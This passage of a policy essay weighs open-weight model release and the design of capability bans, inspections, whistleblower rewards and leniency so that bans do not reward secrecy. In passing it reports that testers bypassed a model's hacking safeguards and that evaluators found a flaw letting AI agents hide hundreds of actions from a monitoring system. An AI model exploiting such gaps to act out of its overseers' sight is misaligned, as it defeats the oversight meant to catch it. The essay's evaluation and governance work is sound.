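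Each such release raises the baseline for the next, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend should change the release threshold. Developers would see how far the danger had grown if they compared a new model with what open models could do two years ago, as well as last month.

### A uniquely hazardous model

If no substitute exists and none is likely soon, release gives almost the full capability to everyone who can run the model. Suppose the model could help a small group cause a catastrophe that does a thousand times as much harm as a year of public evidence does good. At Commey's discount rate, evidence that keeps the same yearly value forever is worth about 2.9 times that yearly value. Release would then do more harm than the evidence is worth if it raised the chance of an immediate catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points.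 The figure of a thousand is invented and could easily be too low for a pandemic.

Much of the evidence in this case could still be gathered if the developer withheld the weights. The developer could let independent testers fine-tune the model under close supervision, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, and the testers could publish what they found. The public would have to trust the testers. I think that is acceptable when a mistake could kill large numbers of people, provided the testers are independent of the developer and can report unfavorable findings.

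How long to withhold the weights depends on the danger. Giving defenders access a few months before the public could help against hacking, but that would probably be far too short a time to develop better defenses against a new biological virus. The developer should review the decision as substitutes appear, since it could be out of date within a year.

### A rival state's model about which little else is known

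The comparison changes again when the developer works in a rival state whose government can use the model whether or not anyone publishes it. Commey considers a similar case, in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Safeguarded release beats controlled access if:

added benefits + gain to defenders > added misuse + (*ρ* × added one-time cost)

With Commey's baseline inputs, the added benefits are 0.26 a year, the added misuse is 0.21, and the one-time cost comes to 0.13 a year. Release is therefore better if defenders gain more than about 0.08 a year. If evidence about the rival's model were worth an extra 0.1 a year, release would be better even if defenders gained nothing.

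Evidence about such a model is probably worth more than evidence about an American one, because British and American evaluators have fewer other ways to study it. In the earlier example with the regulator, public evidence was worth 0.20 when testers also had private access and 1.24 when they had none.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows both the evidence that open weights provide and the risk they create. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to check its claim, and open weights let skeptical researchers do so, though they also give attackers the same access. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened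 the model more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This resembles Commey's defender-first window, but nobody appears to have measured how much protection the partners deployed before the weights were published.

The case for publication is much weaker if the rival's model is also uniquely hazardous. Criminals and other states would benefit from the release, although the rival's own government would gain nothing. Foreign evaluators would learn how dangerous the model was, but everyone else would get the model at the same time. Private access for a few trusted evaluators would be far better, if the rival agreed to it.

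Western governments can't make this choice for Chinese developers. Webster notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving development and security equal weight, and Beijing will decide for itself what that means. Other governments can decide whether to support an international rule that makes publishing riskier for Z.ai or Moonshot. For models of moderate hazard, they could lose more from such a rule than they gain, because the Chinese government would keep the capability and they would know less about it.

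## Can a ban be written so that it does not reward secrecy?

In the payoff model, a ban rewards secrecy when a developer expects to do better by hiding a forbidden ability than by giving it up. Lawmakers can change this by raising the chance of catching violations in closed and hidden models, or by making it easier and safer to remove the ability.

### The same duties for open and closed models

Publishing a model's weights adds much less legal risk if the ban covers possession and inspectors test every model the same way, with its refusals removed.

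The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to treating open and closed models on the market equally. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), developers must evaluate and red-team (deliberately attack) general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not when their models pose systemic risk, which it presumes above that threshold. However, a model that a company uses only for its own research generally falls outside the Act, as do systems used exclusively for military purposes. A capability ban with the same scope would make publishing a model about as risky as selling it, but would barely restrict in-house research.

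California's SB 53 requires the largest developers, whether their models are open or closed, to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also requires incident reports and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't forbid any capability, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is probably too small to affect decisions about a leading model.

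Equal duties for open and closed models also have little effect if testers can't examine the closed ones properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A ban would need to be more specific, for instance by giving inspectors the right to fine-tune a model, run it without safeguards and keep a frozen copy for later tests.

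Even a capable government institute can lack access to a model when it needs to test it. AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

Lawmakers would probably exempt some developers from a ban, licensing them to keep models with hacking skills for defensive work. If only closed developers could get a license, the ban would reward withholding weights, even if its other rules treated open and closed developers equally. An exemption would therefore need to cover specific models and require continuing inspection.

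### Outside evaluators inside known companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could help deter closed violations by catching more of them. In the worked example with a penalty of 40, selling closed access stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch more than half of closed violations.

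OpenAI had already run a pilot from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

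Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which it announced on October 15, gives the evaluators more freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
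| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models and internal records, with no access to the company's Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, subject to confidentiality redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

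The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Most of the OpenAI details come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It concludes that the company hasn't met Altman's pledge, which seems right. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

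OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

For a capability ban, what assessors are asked to study matters as much as the access they get. OpenAI's assessors are mainly studying whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. They could do this well without finding out whether a model can help build a biological weapon. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, comes closer to that question in its current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. But it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, so it needs the company's approval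 to publish.

Both companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

A law could avoid this conflict by having the regulator choose and pay the inspectors. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Mandatory inspection would also stop a developer from ending an evaluation that was close to revealing a banned capability.

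### Finding programs that nobody has declared

Inspecting known companies more closely could push some of them to hide their models. To prevent this in the worked example, inspectors need at least a 30% chance of finding a hidden model.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify rules about large-scale computing:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has run | Unsolved technical and security problems |
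| Devices that intercept data between chips | Work that doesn't match the developer's declaration | Devices need further design and vetting |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work can't explain | Inspectors need secure facilities to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden projects and false declarations | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
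| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Other countries may be unable to verify the findings |

Together, the technical methods account for how chips are used. A registry shows where the chips are, and sensors estimate how much computing they have done. Inspectors rerun part of the developer's declared work to check whether that work would have used as much computing as the sensors estimated. If the chips could have done much more work than the developer declared, inspectors investigate the difference. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can help find chips that never appeared in the registry.

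The three methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Most of the technical methods need more research before they could withstand a determined government. But Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing security cameras in declared data centers.

Combining several weak detection methods raises the chance of finding a hidden model. If three independent methods each have a 15% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. At 10% each, the chance is about 27%, slightly below what the worked example requires. These figures are invented, and real methods would not be fully independent. For example, a government that hires only loyal staff makes both whistleblowing and interviews less useful.

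#### Whistleblowers

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does is 33% with 200 people, but less than 10% with 50. If AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and relying on insiders to report violations will become less effective.

Rewards and protection could make each person who knows of a violation more likely to report it. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. With the same percentages, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation under SB 53's maximum penalty, which may not be enough for a well-paid researcher who expects reporting to end their career. People reporting on their own governments might need asylum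 for themselves and their families.

Protection for employees should cover contact with inspectors as well as formal complaints. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

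#### Distributed training

A developer can avoid building a large, visible data center by spreading training across many small sites. Rahman estimates that a developer could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold this way with about $31 million of hardware, while keeping every site too small to fall under the registration rules researchers have proposed. Passing California's 10²⁶ threshold would take about $3.8 billion of hardware, and the model would be only as good as one trained normally with about a fifth as much computing.

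No developer would spend billions to avoid a $1 million fine, but a state might spend that much to keep a valuable weapon. The estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain. The biggest published run that Rahman cites used about 0.5% of 10²⁶ operations.

Distributed training lowers the chance of detection but makes hiding less valuable. It wastes computing power and so requires more chips, which makes tracking chips more useful. Rahman considers the most effective countermeasures to be chip tracking, whistleblowers, traditional intelligence work and limits on unregistered hardware. Monitoring internet traffic would probably do little, because developers can disguise their traffic.

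Chip tracking is least useful for small projects. Baker and colleagues' methods are designed to oversee thousands of chips running for months, but a specialized biology model may need far less computing. President Biden's 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. A ban on biological capabilities would also need a lower threshold, and inspectors would probably still miss some of the smallest projects.

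### Leniency for developers that come forward

A strict ban on possession can punish the developers it should encourage. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and if it has a banned capability, they have already broken the law. The earlier worked example assumed that removing the capability ended the legal risk, but a ban could still penalize having possessed it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the regulator learns about the violation, and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty is then 20, so removing the ability and publishing the model yields 10 − *s*, where *s* is the cost of removal. Hiding the model yields 10, so the developer never gains by removing the ability. If the law waives the penalty for violations that developers report promptly, removal yields 30 − *s* again, which is better than hiding whenever *s* is less than 20.

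Competition authorities in the US and Europe use leniency against price-fixing. The first company to confess can escape its fine, so each member of a cartel worries that another will confess first. An AI developer usually has no partner who could report it, but its employees could. Rewarding whistleblowers therefore gives managers a reason to report a banned capability before an employee does.

Leniency would need a short deadline, perhaps a few weeks after the first test that shows the banned ability, and shouldn't apply once an investigation has started. Otherwise, a developer could use a forbidden model for a year and confess when inspectors arrived. Developers would also need to test their models at set points during training, or they could avoid the deadline by not running the tests.

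#### Checking that the ability is gone

The developer's own test results shouldn't be enough to earn permission to release a model after capability removal. Independent testers would need the exact weights that the developer plans to publish, and they would need to try to restore the ability. A reasonable check would have four parts:

1. Testers run hacking or biology tests that the developer hasn't seen.
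2. They fine-tune the model on relevant and unrelated material, with a fixed budget of money, time and computing power.
3. They compare the result with an earlier version of the model and with what people can already do using other open models.
4. If the developer claims to have filtered its training data, inspectors check the data and rerun part of the training to confirm that the developer used it.

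Outside review of a developer's testing has a precedent. METR says it reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss before release and later published its recommendations and what OpenAI did in response. Rerunning part of a training run to check it is a less mature method. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem.

No test can prove that nobody will ever restore the ability, so the law could guarantee that a developer that passed the agreed test would face no penalty if someone later restored it with a larger budget. In the earlier example of unreliable removal, the most a developer would pay to remove the ability would then rise from 14 back to 22.

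The public would bear the remaining risk. Such a guarantee makes sense for moderate hacking abilities, where defenders can respond. For an ability that could cause a pandemic, regulators should probably require developers to filter training data and refuse release if fine-tuning restores any substantial part of the skill.

### Testing weights without publishing them

Some models will be too dangerous to publish whatever the law says about possession. Giving outsiders controlled access can still make closed violations easier to detect, but the arrangements differ in who can check the results:

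| Arrangement | Who sees the detailed evidence | Who can repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Anyone who can run the model | Anyone who can run the model |
| Controlled access for vetted researchers | The researchers and the developer | Other vetted researchers, if the developer keeps the same version |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators and the developer | Usually nobody without a new agreement |
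| Foreign inspectors | The inspectors and perhaps their governments | Inspectors from other countries, if the treaty allows it |

Readers can't check conclusions that rest on nonpublic evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on such evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR tries to indicate which of its own conclusions depend on that evidence.

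Even so, outsiders with controlled access can learn about models that have no public customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control over the report.

Short visits are a weaker substitute. Researchers investigating OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack had a total of only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete or wrong. Testers looking for a hidden ability would need enough time to fine-tune the model and investigate surprising results.

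Secure hardware could reduce the conflict between transparency and security when the inspectors are foreign. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would run only code that both sides have approved, so a British inspector could test a Chinese model without being able to copy it. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments.

Inspectors also need to know that they have the right model. A treaty could require developers to register a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Two teams could then confirm that they had tested the same file. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal whether the developer had other models, so the treaty would still need chip accounting and whistleblowers.

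### Delayed release and registration

A waiting period before release gives testers time to examine a model while the developer can still change its plans. But if the wait applies only to open weights, it makes withholding them more attractive. In the worked example with a penalty of 20, open developers would pay up to 16 to remove the capability rather than sell closed access. A wait that costs them 5 lowers that limit to 11. Applying the same wait to closed sales restores the limit to 16, provided it costs closed developers as much.

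A fixed six-month wait would also delay researchers and customers needlessly if testers found nothing forbidden after three weeks. Regulators could instead set a minimum testing period, extend it if the tests revealed a problem, and set a deadline for the decision.

Registration burdens a developer much less than delay does. China's interim scheme applies only to exports, so a company doesn't have to register a model it keeps at home. Requiring registration at the start of a large training run would cover open, closed and in-house models. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that they will.

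The main benefit of requiring developers to register large training runs is that inspectors would not have to prove what a hidden model could do. Finding a large unregistered run would be enough to penalize the developer, which would effectively raise the detection rate for secret programs. But spies would target the register, and officials could use it to pressure developers privately. The law could limit both risks by restricting the register to each run's developer, location, computing power and fingerprint, and by requiring officials to give written reasons for blocking a release.

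### What if a rival state refuses inspection?

All of these measures depend on inspectors having access. If China or the United States accepted a ban but refused foreign inspection, other countries could still download and test open models but would learn little about secret ones. The ban would then be much easier to enforce against open developers than against military laboratories.

The way governments would enforce such an agreement adds to the reward for secrecy. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a violation damages a government's reputation only if others believe the evidence, and the most convincing evidence would come from weights that anyone can test.

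Treating refusal itself as a violation would do some damage to a state's reputation even when nobody could prove that it had a hidden model. That might influence a government that valued the agreement, but probably not one that valued the weapon more. If secrecy makes a hidden model worth 22 to a state, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 40 deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 55%. Intelligence agencies working without inspectors may not detect hidden models that reliably.

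Governments can also offer something in return for inspection access. American export controls keep many advanced chips out of China, including chips for harmless uses. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable verification of how buyers use chips could replace some broad restrictions. Offering more chips in exchange for inspection might appeal to Beijing, though American officials would worry that China would keep the chips and expel the inspectors.

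Governments have accepted intrusive checks before, when they were frightened enough. Finke notes that members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an unprecedented degree of international control. Governments may not yet be as worried about AI, and the countries with the most advanced models would have the most to reveal.

Negotiators could also delay penalties for possession until both the United States and China had admitted inspectors to declared data centers and accepted short-notice visits elsewhere. If either later refused, the penalties would be suspended for everyone after a notice period. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a limit on training compute, partly because a company can build a large data center in about that time. The same period might work here, although a state with a hidden model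 could already be ahead.

Conditional penalties wouldn't reveal a secret program, but they would keep Moonshot from being penalized for a published model while a military laboratory kept a similar one without inspection. Each government could inspect its own closed developers, protect whistleblowers and forgive prompt self-reports without waiting for its rival. If neither the United States nor China will admit foreign inspectors, a possession ban is probably premature, and they would do better to start with chip counts, incident reports and joint tests of models that developers agree to provide.
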